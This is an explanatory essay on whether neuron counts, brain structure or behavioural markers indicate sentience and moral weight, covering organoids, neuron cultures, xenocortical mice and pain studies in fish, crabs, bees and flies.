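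The surveys do not determine the exponent a either. We can put a median answer into the weight formula, using cortical neurons, and solve for a. The median answer for cows gives 0.99 in Alexander's sample but 0.45 in Moss and Sleegers' data without refusals. For lobsters, the values are 0.69 and 0.36. Alexander's respondents were also unusual, since 42% were vegetarians and 80% had already come across the moral argument for eating beef instead of chicken. Even a large and representative survey would only measure how people value animals, and people could be wrong.

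### Shriver's objections

Shriver finds few explicit arguments for why more neurons should mean more moral weight. He considers the strongest ones and concludes that none justifies relying on neuron counts alone.

One argument is that more neurons make an animal more intelligent and that more intelligent animals matter more. Shriver doubts both steps. How much a brain can process also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they are and how often they can fire. The tissue of small brains tends to use energy faster, so it can support more computation for its size. Honeybees can learn surprisingly difficult tasks with fewer than a million neurons.

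The inference from intelligence to moral weight is even weaker. Most people do not think a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse than an adult on an intelligence test. Intelligence might even reduce suffering, since a person at the dentist knows the pain will soon end, while an animal in pain may not. Shriver allows that a creature with very few neurons might be unable to suffer, and that more neurons might deepen suffering up to a point and then lessen it.

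A second argument is that additional neurons produce more consciousness, or stronger pleasures and pains. Brain scans don't clearly support this. Activity in certain regions tends to rise as people report worse pain, but the scans track changes within one person much better than differences between people. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained a program to recognise physical pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy, and it relied on reduced activity in some places as well as increased activity in others. Studies of brain volume also have mixed results. One found that people with a thicker cortex in a region that processes touch were more sensitive to painful heat and cold, but people with chronic pain usually have less volume in pain-related regions.

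Shriver also imagines replacing one direct connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network would then have 62.5% more neurons but would still produce the same output for every input. The weight formula would nevertheless give it 62.5% more moral weight with a = 1, and about 27% more with a = 0.5.

The example counts against the idea that neurons add moral weight just by being there. It is a weaker objection to using neuron counts as a proxy, because a proxy only has to be accurate for brains that exist. Brains tend to eliminate redundant neurons, and animals that spend energy on tissue they do not need are at an evolutionary disadvantage, so an animal's extra neurons usually do something. This defence of the proxy is weaker for neurons on a chip, because they did not evolve as a system and many of them may contribute nothing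 to the task.

One version of the argument survives this objection. It is about how finely a creature can evaluate its experiences. Suppose that extra neurons let an animal distinguish a hundred degrees of pain instead of ten. Shriver describes two ways to understand this change, which he takes from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. The worst pain may stay as bad as before, with smaller steps leading up to it, or the scale may get longer, so that the worst pain becomes worse. More neurons would increase the capacity to suffer only in the second case. Shriver sees no particular reason to believe that the scale gets longer, but nothing he cites rules it out.

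Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, has suggested that the proportion of neurons active in pain may matter, rather than their number. If so, a small animal whose injury activates most of its neurons could suffer more than a large animal whose injury activates more neurons but a smaller share of them. In such cases, neuron counts would be misleading and could even put the animals in the wrong order.

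The remaining argument is that each ability relevant to welfare requires a minimum number of neurons, so an animal with more neurons is likely to have more of these abilities. Shriver agrees that there is a minimum, but asks why we should not test for the abilities directly. Researchers have proposed several candidate abilities, such as learning that a rule has been reversed or linking two events separated by a gap in time. If a bee passes such a test, its low neuron count is no reason to ignore the result. A neuron culture has no body and few ways to respond, so we can test it for fewer abilities. This makes it more tempting to rely on the neuron count, but does not make the count more reliable.

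### Why counts might still deserve some weight

Shriver thinks using neuron counts is clearly better than ignoring animals, because a low weight is probably closer to the truth than zero. He recommends including them in a combined measure with other evidence, such as tests of learning and memory. This modest role leaves open how much of the final score should depend on the count. *Against Fetishizing Cortical Neurons*, a 2019 reply to Alexander, suggests that the capacity to suffer may depend on deeper parts of the brain rather than the cortex, so it would presumably give cortical counts very little weight.

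Shriver also wants any measure based on neuron counts to allow for the possibility that all sentient animals matter equally. Some philosophers defend this view on evolutionary grounds. Pleasure and pain may signal how good or bad an animal's situation is compared with the alternatives, and a beetle's worst situation is as bad for the beetle as ours is for us. If experience directly reflects how bad a situation is for the animal, the beetle's worst pain could matter as much as a human's.

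Allowing for the possibility of equal weight greatly raises the expected weight of small animals. If a human counts as 1 and equal weight has a 10% probability, the fruit fly's expected weight is at least 0.1, about 60,000 times the figure that the formula gives with a = 1. Critics object that estimates combining several theories, including those from the same research project, overrate tiny animals in this way.

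The objection is that the result depends on the unit of measurement. Someone might give a probability of one half to each of two theories, one on which moral weight is proportional to neuron count and one on which a fly and a human matter equally. If we fix the human's value at 1, the fly is worth 0.0000016 on the first theory and 1 on the second, so its average value is about 0.5. If we instead fix the fly's value at 1, the human is worth about 614,000 on the first theory and 1 on the second. The human's average value is then about 307,000, which makes the fly worth about 0.000003 of a human. The two answers differ by a factor of about 150,000, even though the person's beliefs are the same in both calculations.

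Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. The result depends on whose value is fixed at 1. Fixing the human's value lets the theories that favour small animals dominate the average. If the fly's value is fixed instead, even a small probability that weight depends on neuron count makes humans matter enormously more. Defenders of higher weights for small animals reply that on other theories, simpler animals feel more intense pain because they have fewer other ways to learn what to avoid. They argue that no method should let the answer depend on whichever unlikely theory implies the largest difference. The problem has no agreed solution. The critics' argument supports including neuron counts in the calculation, but it does not show how much influence they should have.

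### No known threshold

Nobody appears to have derived a value of N* from evidence. Shriver does not say how many neurons welfare-related abilities need at minimum. Chong gives no number either, and MacAskill avoids the question by giving even beetles a small weight.

The requirements for pain do not by themselves imply that an animal needs many neurons. Suppose that an animal needs to distinguish 16 places on its body and 16 levels of intensity. Eight neurons that are each either on or off can represent all 256 combinations, because 2⁸ = 256. The animal would need more neurons to detect the damage and respond to it, but *C. elegans* does both with 302 in total. A much higher threshold would have to come from a further requirement, such as memory or a unified map of the body. The threshold would then be a claim about what the neurons do or how they connect, rather than their number.

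We can learn very little about a CL1 by estimating N* from the cases that people agree on. If a single neuron is not sentient and a mouse is, then N* is between 1 and 71 million, if it exists. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is only a 0.3% chance that N* is 200,000 or lower. If every tenfold step is equally likely, so that N* is as likely to fall between 100 and 1,000 as between 100,000 and a million, the chance is 68%. Both assumptions are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but neither is based on evidence about neurons.

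Researchers could test this view on animals of the same species with very different neuron counts, such as the tank-raised tilapia. They could check whether the fish with the fewest neurons protect an injury, or give up food to avoid harm, as readily as those with the most. If so, a threshold within the tilapia's range would be harder to defend. If the fish with fewer neurons did these things less readily, that would be the first direct sign that the number of neurons affects such behavior, although researchers would have to separate its effect from those of body size and crowding.

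## The view that brain structure matters more than number

Many researchers think that sentience requires particular circuits, and that neuron count matters only because building those circuits takes a certain number of neurons. Much of the evidence for this view comes from people and animals missing a large part of the brain.

### People without a cerebellum

The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, four times as many as the cortex. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) writes that anyone who tried to locate consciousness by counting neurons would pick the cerebellum and be "completely wrong". The cerebellum seems to predict what a movement will feel like, so that the brain can notice errors. Birch accepts that these computations could have turned out to be essential to experience, but says the evidence is strongly against it.

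Some of that evidence comes from the few people who are born without a cerebellum. The best-known case is a Chinese woman whose doctors discovered that hers was missing when she was 24. Her speech was hard to understand until she was six, and she didn't walk unaided until she was seven, but nobody doubted that she was conscious. Birch describes her condition as compatible with otherwise normal cognitive development. That may be too strong as a general claim, since other researchers have linked damage to the cerebellum with problems in language, planning and emotion, though none of these problems suggests that the person feels nothing.

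People without a cerebellum pose a problem for the view that moral weight depends on the neuron count of the whole brain. They have about 17 billion neurons, a fifth of the usual number. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, their interests count a fifth as much as other people's. If it is proportional to the square root, they count a little under half as much. Hardly anyone would accept either result. Advocates of neuron counts can count only cortical neurons, as some already do, but they then need a reason to prefer the cortex, and that reason will be about what the cortex does or how it is built.

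A common explanation for the difference is that the cerebellum consists of many similar circuits that work in parallel and exchange few signals, whereas areas of the cortex constantly exchange signals. This fits the human evidence, but the two structures differ in many ways, and it is a guess that this difference is the important one. The cerebellum shows that 69 billion neurons can contribute little or nothing to experience, but not which arrangement of neurons would contribute to it.

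### Five positions on the circuits that matter

Birch orders the five serious proposals by how many animals they would include. He thinks current evidence supports each enough for policymakers to take it seriously, but none enough to be the only one they consider. The neocortex, which appears in most of the proposals, is the layered tissue that makes up most of a mammal's cortex.

| What sentience requires | Mouse | Zebrafish | Honeybee |
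|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits that only primates have, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| The neocortex | Possible | Excluded | Excluded |
| The neocortex, or a structure that does the same work in another kind of brain | Possible | Open | Open |
| The midbrain and connected structures below the cortex | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
| The midbrain, or a structure that does the same work in another kind of brain | Possible | Possible | Possible |

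Even the mouse would not be sentient under the most restrictive position Birch includes. He leaves out stricter positions, such as the idea that sentience requires language, because people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. He also leaves out the idea that a spinal cord could be sentient without a brainstem.

### The cortex, and whether fish can feel pain

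The neuroscientist Brian Key argues that fish do not feel pain because they have no neocortex. He starts from the premise that what a nervous system can do depends on how it is built. In humans, he argues, feeling pain depends on the cortex, whose layers, columns and two-way connections let it amplify signals and combine them across regions. Fish have nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to damaging stimuli, and they react to injury, but Key concludes that they do so without feeling anything.

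The main objection is that Key's evidence shows how humans produce pain, and other brains might produce it differently. Birds are the usual test case because their forebrains have clusters of neurons where mammals' have layers. A strict version of Key's argument would imply that crows and parrots, like fish, can't feel pain. Most scientists who connect consciousness with the cortex avoid this conclusion. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once, and a brain without a neocortex might do that too.

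Defenders of this broader position cannot use Key's simple test of whether fish are sentient, which is to look for a neocortex. They have to say which function matters and then find out whether a fish brain performs it, and both steps are much harder than checking the anatomy.

### The midbrain, and children without most of their cortex

Bjorn Merker, another neuroscientist, argued in 2007 that a basic form of experience does not require the cortex. He located it in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The midbrain receives information about the animal's surroundings, the position of its body and needs such as hunger. An animal has to combine all three to decide what to do next. Merker proposed that the midbrain and the structures around it combine them in a single model of the animal's situation, and that this model is the basis of experience.

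Merker's most striking evidence came from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which a child is born with fluid where most of the cortex should be. He described children who were awake and alert, smiled and laughed during play, cried or arched their backs when upset, and responded differently to familiar people. Many doctors had assumed such children were in a vegetative state. Birch treats people with this condition as sentience candidates, his term for systems with enough evidence of possible sentience to call for precautions.

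Sceptics reply that brainstem circuits might produce a smile or a cry with no feeling behind it. Many of the children also have some cortex left. Merker doubted that the remnants could explain what he saw, but it is difficult to be sure. Another objection draws on blindsight, in which some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see. This is probably because visual information reaches other parts of the brain by routes that include the midbrain. The same routes might also be able to produce a cry without conscious pain.

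Merker's defenders can answer that people with blindsight grew up with a whole cortex, so their midbrains may have come to depend on it, unlike the midbrain of a child born without one. They can also point out that blindsight affects one sense in a person who remains conscious, so it is weak evidence of what a midbrain could do as the main integrating structure.

Both sides agree that humans need a working brainstem to be conscious. Birch says that most cortex theorists see the brainstem as something like a computer's power cable, which the computer needs to run a program but which doesn't run the program itself. On Merker's theory, the midbrain helps run the program. On either view, an ordinary adult who lost the brainstem would lose consciousness, so we cannot use such injuries to decide between them.

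### The insect counterpart

If the midbrain matters because of what it does, an animal without one might still be sentient. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects have a counterpart, made up mainly of the central complex, a group of connected structures in the middle of the brain. The central complex helps an insect keep track of which way it is facing and where it is going. They claimed that it works with other regions to combine information about the surroundings with the insect's own movements and needs into a model of its surroundings, much as the midbrain does in Merker's account. They did not extend the argument to roundworms, because they saw no evidence that worms have such a model.

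The central complex of a fruit fly has about 3,000 neurons by the usual estimates, and a CL1 has more than 60 times as many. If Barron and Klein are right about how much arrangement matters, a fly could be sentient while a culture with more neurons but no comparable circuit is not.

Barron and Klein's argument depends on Merker's claim that midbrain activity is enough for experience in vertebrates, and on a second claim that the insect circuit resembles the midbrain in the respect that produces experience. Critics can reject either claim separately. A warehouse robot also combines a map, its own position and a low-battery signal to decide where to go, and few people think this makes it conscious. Barron and Klein therefore need to say what the insect's model has that the robot's lacks. They need a separate argument for valence, since a creature could experience space from its own point of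 view without anything feeling good or bad. Behavioural tests on insects may help with that question, but they do not show which part of the brain is responsible.

### Mice that grew up without a cortex

Children with hydranencephaly differ in how much cortex they have left and in what else is wrong with their brains. Researchers can control both much better in mice. In September 2026, Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues at Stanford University published a study in *Nature* that compared ordinary mice with two altered groups, one with almost no cortex and one with human brain tissue in place of cortex. Nita Farahany, who studies law and philosophy, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth describe the results in detail in *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026). Farahany served unpaid on the external board that advised the researchers on ethics.

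Cottier explains in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* that the team deleted a gene controlling the formation of the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. About 98% of the cortex never developed, and most of the hippocampus was missing. The mice had about half the normal brain volume, but they lost a smaller share of their neurons because most of a mouse's neurons are in its small, densely packed cerebellum. WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* puts the loss at 14 million neurons, about a fifth of the usual total.

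These mice looked surprisingly normal. They could move around, see, hear and smell, according to International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*. Sergiu Pașca, who led the research, says in Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'* that an observer "can't really honestly tell" the difference. Closer tests showed problems with fine movements, short-term memory and contact with other mice. H. Isaac Chen, a neurosurgeon who did not take part, was less surprised, because earlier studies had suggested that mice can function without a cortex.

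In the second altered group, the researchers injected four human cortical organoids into the empty space a few days after birth. Each had about 100,000 neurons, and within a few months the four together had about 4 million. In seven mice measured after three months, the human tissue made up about 92% of cortical tissue by volume. It had acquired blood vessels and sent fibres deep into the mouse brain, some of which reached the spinal cord.

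After six months, the human tissue still resembled the cortex of a human fetus around the middle of pregnancy, because human neurons develop about 20 times more slowly than a mouse's (Starr, 2026, *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened*). The tissue lacked the organised layers of a normal human or mouse cortex. The mice kept their own sense organs and all the main brain structures below the cortex.

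The table summarises four of the behavioural results that Farahany and Seth describe. The Y-maze tests whether a mouse remembers which parts of a maze it has already explored. In trace conditioning, an animal learns to connect two events separated by a short gap.

| Test | Ordinary mice | Mice without most of their cortex | Mice with human tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in the Y-maze | Better than chance | No better than chance | Better than chance |
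| Trace conditioning | Normal | Impaired | Impaired |
| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | More | More | Less than both other groups |
| Walking after a period of low oxygen | No new problems | No new problems | Impaired |

The transplants therefore seem to have restored some memory, and Pașca says that they also improved the animals' behaviour towards other mice. But the maze result, as Farahany and Seth report it, is that one group scored above chance and another did not, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the two groups. It is also uncertain how the human neurons helped. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the team documented how the human cells connected to the mouse brain, but did not show that the two work together. The tissue could have helped partly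 by supporting the mouse neurons around it, without processing any information about the maze.

### What the altered mice might feel

Mice without a cortex still walk, look and sniff, but this behaviour is compatible with very different conclusions about their moral status. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, such a mouse has about 80% of the moral weight of an ordinary mouse. If Merker is right, it may be able to suffer as badly as any other mouse. If sentience requires the neocortex, it probably feels nothing, or almost nothing if the remaining 2% of its cortex still supports some feeling. Circuits outside the cortex can control walking, looking and sniffing whether or not the animal feels anything.

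The study weakens one argument for sentience. People often infer that a mouse has experiences from the purposeful way it moves and explores. If most of that behaviour survives without a cortex, it cannot be evidence for any experience that the cortex produces. A midbrain theorist will take the same result as a sign of how much the rest of the brain can do, so the result is compatible with both the cortical and midbrain views.

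The human tissue makes the question harder. Farahany and Seth think there may be "nothing at all" that it is like to be one of the mice that received it. Waves of activity crossed the tissue in about a tenth of a second, more like the activity of a fetal cortex than the complex, less synchronised activity of a waking one. But they add that experience remains plausible on theories that locate it in the brainstem. They also consider the mice's impairment in trace conditioning, a form of learning that some researchers use as a sign of consciousness in animals. Since the mice without transplants had the same impairment, the test may show only that the original cortex is missing.

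Mice with human tissue avoided the centre of the chamber more than either other group. Researchers usually interpret this avoidance as a sign of something like anxiety. If anxiety in these mice involves an unpleasant experience, the transplant may have improved their memory while making them feel worse. A score based only on the recovery of lost abilities would not reflect this possible harm.

The researchers ended the study when the human cells were about six months old. Farahany told WYSO that they wanted to stop before a connection that researchers regard as a hallmark of consciousness could form. This connection links the cortex to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and some researchers think a human fetus needs it to be conscious. The timing is hard to apply to a mouse. Farahany and Seth say many of these links were already in place three to four months after birth, although the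 tissue still lacked other cells that a working network would need.

### Birch's brainstem rule

Researchers cannot yet say which structure produces sentience, but they still have to decide how to treat the tissue they grow. Birch proposes looking for a feature that would make sentience a serious possibility on at least one credible theory. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help them identify welfare risks and design precautions. Calling a system a candidate does not mean that it is probably sentient.

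Birch proposes that a neural organoid is a sentience candidate, whatever its size, if it develops or grows connections to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial replacement for the brainstem would also count if it did the same work. He points out that bees are sentience candidates with about a million neurons and that some organoids already have a similar number, so he finds smallness an unconvincing reason to rule organoids out.

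According to every theory in Birch's range, a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is not sentient, which is why doctors may remove organs from registered donors who are brain-dead. This explains why organoids without a brainstem cause less concern. It does not show that adding a brainstem would make them sentient, since a brainstem could be necessary for sentience but not sufficient. For that step, Birch relies on Merker and others who think the midbrain can support experience by itself. He regards their view as a realistic possibility, which is enough for his rule because it only identifies candidates for sentience.

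A flat culture of cortical neurons would fail the test at any size. Even one with 16 billion neurons, as many as a human cortex, would have no brainstem and no cycle of sleep and waking, so the rule would give no reason for precautions. An organoid a hundred thousand times smaller might qualify if it had a working brainstem. Scientists already grow organoids that model the midbrain, mostly to study Parkinson's disease, but these would qualify only if their activity regulated arousal in the way that Birch describes.

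The CL1 does not appear to have an artificial brainstem either, since neither its software nor its life-support system is known to switch the culture between sleep and waking. A program that switched a culture between active and quiet periods would be a harder case. Birch warns that artificial systems of this kind could create risks. But a simple timer would not integrate the senses, the body and the animal's needs, which Merker considers important. To apply the rule to such a device, we would have to decide how much of a brainstem's work the replacement must do.

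The rule also separates the organoids in the Stanford mice, which are connected to a living brainstem, from similar organoids in a dish, which have none. Birch says that animals with such implants are clearly sentient because the host is. The open question is how the human tissue changes what the animal can feel.

People who worry most about animals with small brains may have the least reason to worry about cortical cultures. Someone who thinks the midbrain is enough for feeling will take fish seriously but should doubt that a sheet of cortical cells feels anything. Those who think only the cortex matters can dismiss fish but have more reason to worry about the cultures, which at least contain the right kind of tissue. Birch calls this an inversion of the usual debate.

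### What the rule could miss

Birch's rule could miss forms of sentience that do not depend on anything like a vertebrate brainstem. If Barron and Klein are right, a fly's sentience depends on a circuit that models the fly's position and needs. Engineers might build a similar circuit from human neurons without giving the device sleep or any general control of arousal. The device could then have the kind of circuit that matters for sentience in the fly and still fail the rule.

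Birch allows for this by making a brainstem sufficient for candidacy but not necessary. A device that fails his test may still qualify for another reason, so failing never shows that a device is safe to ignore. This answers the objection in theory but less well in practice, because a company or regulator with only one clear test may assume that any device that fails it is safe to ignore, particularly if the device has no behaviour that could raise doubts.

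Another reply is that we cannot take precautions for every conceivable kind of sentience. Some versions of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, imply that even a kidney organoid has some form of experience. Birch sets this view aside for practical purposes because he thinks it lacks evidence. Without such a limit, a regulator could not decide which tissues to protect or what would be good for them. But the limit could also exclude an unfamiliar kind of sentience, since there may be no evidence for it until somebody knows what to look for.

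Cortical tissue is a more immediate difficulty, because several established theories give the cortex the central role. In 2019, Trujillo and colleagues reported that cortical organoids they had kept for ten months produced bursts of coordinated activity, which grew stronger and more frequent over time. The team trained a statistical model to estimate the age of premature babies from recordings of their brain activity, then applied it to the organoids. For organoids older than 25 weeks, its estimates were better than chance. Birch stresses that this does not make an organoid equivalent to a baby's brain, but he calls the result a wake-up call. These organoids had no brainstem, and his rule does not specify how much such activity would be enough to make them candidates.

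## The view that behaviour shows which small brains can suffer

Researchers who disagree about which circuits produce feeling can still compare what animals do. They start with mammals, because almost everyone accepts that mammals can suffer. They list mammalian behaviours that are better explained by felt pain than by reflex, such as nursing an injured leg, and look for these "markers of sentience" in other animals. The method does not use neuron counts, so nursing a wound is equally strong evidence of sentience in a crab and in a mouse.

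### The eight criteria

In 1991, a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published an influential early list of criteria for judging whether an animal can feel pain. One criterion was that the animal responds to a harmful stimulus much as a human would. But people pull their hand off a hot stove before they feel pain, so a similar reflex in an animal is poor evidence of pain. Another criterion was that the animal is unwilling to go through the procedure again. But even jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, become more sensitive to a stimulus after one exposure, and this could be mistaken for unwillingness.

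*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) replaced this list with eight stricter criteria. The team reviewed more than 300 studies to help the British government decide whether its animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The table gives an example of each criterion and the team's confidence that each of three groups of animals meets it.

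| Criterion | Example | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Some nerve cells in a squid's fin fire only when something damages the tissue | Very high | High | High |
| Brain regions that integrate the senses | One region combines touch, smell and sight | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Acid in an octopus's arm keeps the nerves to its brain active until an anaesthetic silences them | High | Low | Low |
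| Response to painkillers | A prawn grooms an acid-treated antenna less after a local anaesthetic | High | Very high | Low |
| Motivational trade-offs | A hermit crab puts up with a stronger shock to keep a better shell | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Flexible self-protection | A shore crab with acid on one eye keeps that eye down in its socket | Very high | Very high | High |
| Associative learning | A fruit fly avoids a smell that came with a shock | Very high | High | Low |
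| Seeking painkillers | An injured mouse prefers the place where it received a drug | High | Very low | Very low |

A trade-off counts as evidence only if the animal seems to weigh harm and reward on a common scale. This requirement is meant to exclude simple cases, such as a sea anemone holding back a reflex when another anemone is present.

The evidence of sentience is rated "very strong" if an animal meets seven or eight criteria with high or very high confidence, "strong" if it meets five or six, and "substantial" if it meets three or four. Octopuses meet seven, true crabs five, and hermit crabs and their relatives three. Laboratory rats would meet all eight, while jellyfish would not convincingly meet any. Birch and colleagues call the scheme a rule of thumb, partly because the criteria are not equally important. Having nociceptors is weak evidence by itself, since an animal could detect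 damage without feeling anything. Seeking out a painkiller when injured is much better evidence.

### Mice that return to where they found relief

Mice cannot report pain, so researchers sometimes study where they choose to spend their time. *The mGluR5 Antagonist Fenobam Induces Analgesic Conditioned Place Preference in Mice* (Lax, George and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on 30 male mice. In half of them, the researchers damaged two branches of the main nerve in a hind leg, a standard way to produce chronic pain. The others had the same surgery without the nerve damage. A week later, each mouse explored a box with two large chambers that had different stripes on the walls. For the next three days, it received a dummy injection in one chamber each morning and fenobam, an experimental painkiller, in the other each afternoon. On the fifth day, it could move freely between the chambers.

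The injured mice spent more time in the chamber where they had received fenobam, and the uninjured mice showed no clear preference. If the drug were simply pleasant, it should have attracted both groups, as morphine did in the same box. More likely, fenobam relieved something unpleasant that only the injured mice had.

The contrast between the groups is less clear than it sounds. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. After correction for the chambers the mice preferred at the start, the p-value was 0.033 for the injured mice and 0.097 for the others, and the researchers did not compare the two groups directly. However, the same pattern appeared in female mice and with a second, related drug, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

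Another experiment shows that this method measures more than reflexes. In *Neuropeptide Y-expressing dorsal horn inhibitory interneurons gate spinal pain and itch signalling*, researchers switched on a group of spinal neurons in mice with the same nerve injury. The mice stopped overreacting to cold on the injured paw but did not come to prefer the chamber where the neurons had been switched on. However, they came to prefer a chamber where they had received gabapentin, a common drug for nerve pain. A treatment can therefore stop an animal from flinching without giving it relief that it will seek out.

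### Fish, from trout to larvae

The best-known experiment on fish used trout, which may have about half as many neurons as a mouse. Researchers injected acid into the lips of some trout and salt water into the lips of others. Only the trout given acid rubbed their lips on the bottom of the tank and rocked from side to side. Morphine reduced both behaviours, according to *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* cites other experiments in which fish traded off the risk of a shock against food or the company of another fish.

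Zebrafish have far fewer neurons than trout but also respond to painkillers. In *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics*, researchers injected zebrafish with acid, and the fish became less active, especially at the higher dose. Morphine reduced this drop in activity, and naloxone, which blocks morphine, cancelled the benefit. Sedation is unlikely to explain morphine's effect, because a sedated fish should move less.

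Zebrafish larvae have half as many neurons as a CL1. Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and Al-Nuaimy (2017), in *Reduction in activity by noxious chemical stimulation is ameliorated by immersion*, found that larvae swam less in 0.1% or 0.25% acetic acid, and that aspirin, lidocaine and morphine all prevented this change. But the larvae swam more in weaker acetic acid and in citric acid, and other researchers have treated more swimming as the sign that larvae detect harm. If moving more and moving less both count as evidence, the test is too easy to pass. Lopez-Luna and colleagues suggest using larvae in place of adult fish in pain research, since the rules that protect adults do not cover larvae. If larvae respond to harm as adults do, that is also a reason to question the exemption.

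Results also differ between species. Acid in the lips makes trout and zebrafish breathe faster than salt water does. In *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod*, cod with acid in their lips breathed no faster than the controls and showed no more circulatory stress, but they hovered near the bottom for longer.

Scientists now agree that bony fish have nociceptors, but they don't agree that fish feel anything when these fire. Brian Key's argument that fish feel no pain drew 43 responses in the journal *Animal Sentience*, and according to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, 83% of them took no firm position. By contrast, the 2026 review *Fish welfare in a changing world* describes fish as having good and bad experiences that depend partly on structures related to the mammalian cortex.

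### Hermit crabs and the price of a shell

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless another is available. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments that rely on this habit, several of them his own. In one, he and a colleague put crabs in either a preferred or a less preferred kind of shell and gave them electric shocks of rising voltage. The crabs left the less preferred shells at an average of 15 volts and the preferred shells at an average of 17.7 volts.

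*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* notes that the crabs first flinched at about the same voltage in both kinds of shell. A reflex should not depend on the quality of the shell, so the flinch looks like a reflex, while leaving the shell looks like a decision. The similar voltages also make it unlikely that the better shells simply delivered a weaker shock.

In another experiment, the voltage of the shocks rose by one volt every ten seconds to a maximum of 25. When the water smelled of a predator, 41% of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80% when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95% when no smell was added. The predator's smell made crabs less likely to leave, but those that left did so at similar voltages in all three groups.

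Elwood recommends this general design for other animals. A researcher pairs something the animal badly needs with a harmful stimulus and measures how much the animal will give up to escape. Changes that outlast the stimulus are especially useful evidence. Crabs that had received shocks were quicker to move into a new shell a day later, and a reflex cannot explain a change that appears so long after the shocks.

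It is unclear how many neurons hermit crabs have. Lobsters, which are related to them, are usually said to have about 100,000. If hermit crabs have a similar number, they have fewer neurons than a bee.

### Bumblebees, hot feeders and sore antennae

Bumblebees probably have about as many neurons as honeybees. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let 41 bumblebees forage one at a time among four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, which were a different colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. After the bees had made several trips, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C, which is hot enough to harm a bee.

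When all four feeders held the same solution, the share of meals that the bees took from the hot pair fell from 50% to 30%. When the cool feeders held a weaker sugar solution, the bees went back to the hot ones more often. Bees prefer sweeter feeders at any temperature, so the important result is that the quality of the alternative made a bigger difference once the 40% feeders were hot. The evidence for this is modest (p = 0.039).

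The bees seem to have chosen feeders from memory. They landed on feeders without drinking an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last. This suggests that they had learned the colours or positions and no longer had to check. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the trade-off takes place in the brain. They describe it as consistent with pain but not as formal proof of it.

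Sceptics had often argued that insects cannot feel pain because they do not tend their injuries, but the evidence that they do not tend them was anecdotal. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, tested whether they do, using 82 bees. They touched one antenna of 30 bees with a probe heated to 65 °C, touched 28 others with an unheated probe, and did not touch the antennae of the rest. Over the next two minutes, the bees in the heat group groomed the touched antenna for 6.65 seconds on average and the other one for 0.75 seconds. Bees touched with the unheated probe groomed the touched antenna for 1.19 seconds and the other for 0.55 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

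Over the full 25 minutes, however, the bees groomed whichever antenna the probe had touched, and the heat made no difference. The researchers suggest that the signal from such a brief touch may have stopped after about two minutes. This is plausible, but they did not record from the nerves to check.

In old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords could still move a leg roughly towards an irritated spot. Gibbons and colleagues reply that the bees' grooming was more precise, and that the antenna's nerves lead directly into the brain. This is good evidence that the brain is involved, but human brains also do many things without any feeling.

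Bees and their relatives now meet five of the eight criteria by the researchers' count, which is "strong" evidence under the grading scheme, but they have not met the most convincing one. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes an experiment in which bees with injured legs could choose between plain sugar water and sugar water with morphine. They showed no greater preference for the morphine than uninjured bees did. The injured bees may have felt no pain, or morphine may have been the wrong drug. Birch and colleagues warn against assuming that invertebrates regulate pain with the same chemicals as vertebrates.

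### Fruit flies and worms

Fruit flies have fewer neurons than a CL1. According to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, they avoid a smell after a single pairing with an electric shock and still remember it 24 hours later. They can also learn through trace conditioning, which was impaired in the mice without a cortex.

In a 2022 review of insect pain, Gibbons and colleagues judged that adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight criteria, more than bees did at the time. That score combines results from different species, so it does not show that any one species, such as the fruit fly, meets all six. Combining species is normal in this field. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, and few people demand separate proof for every other mammal.

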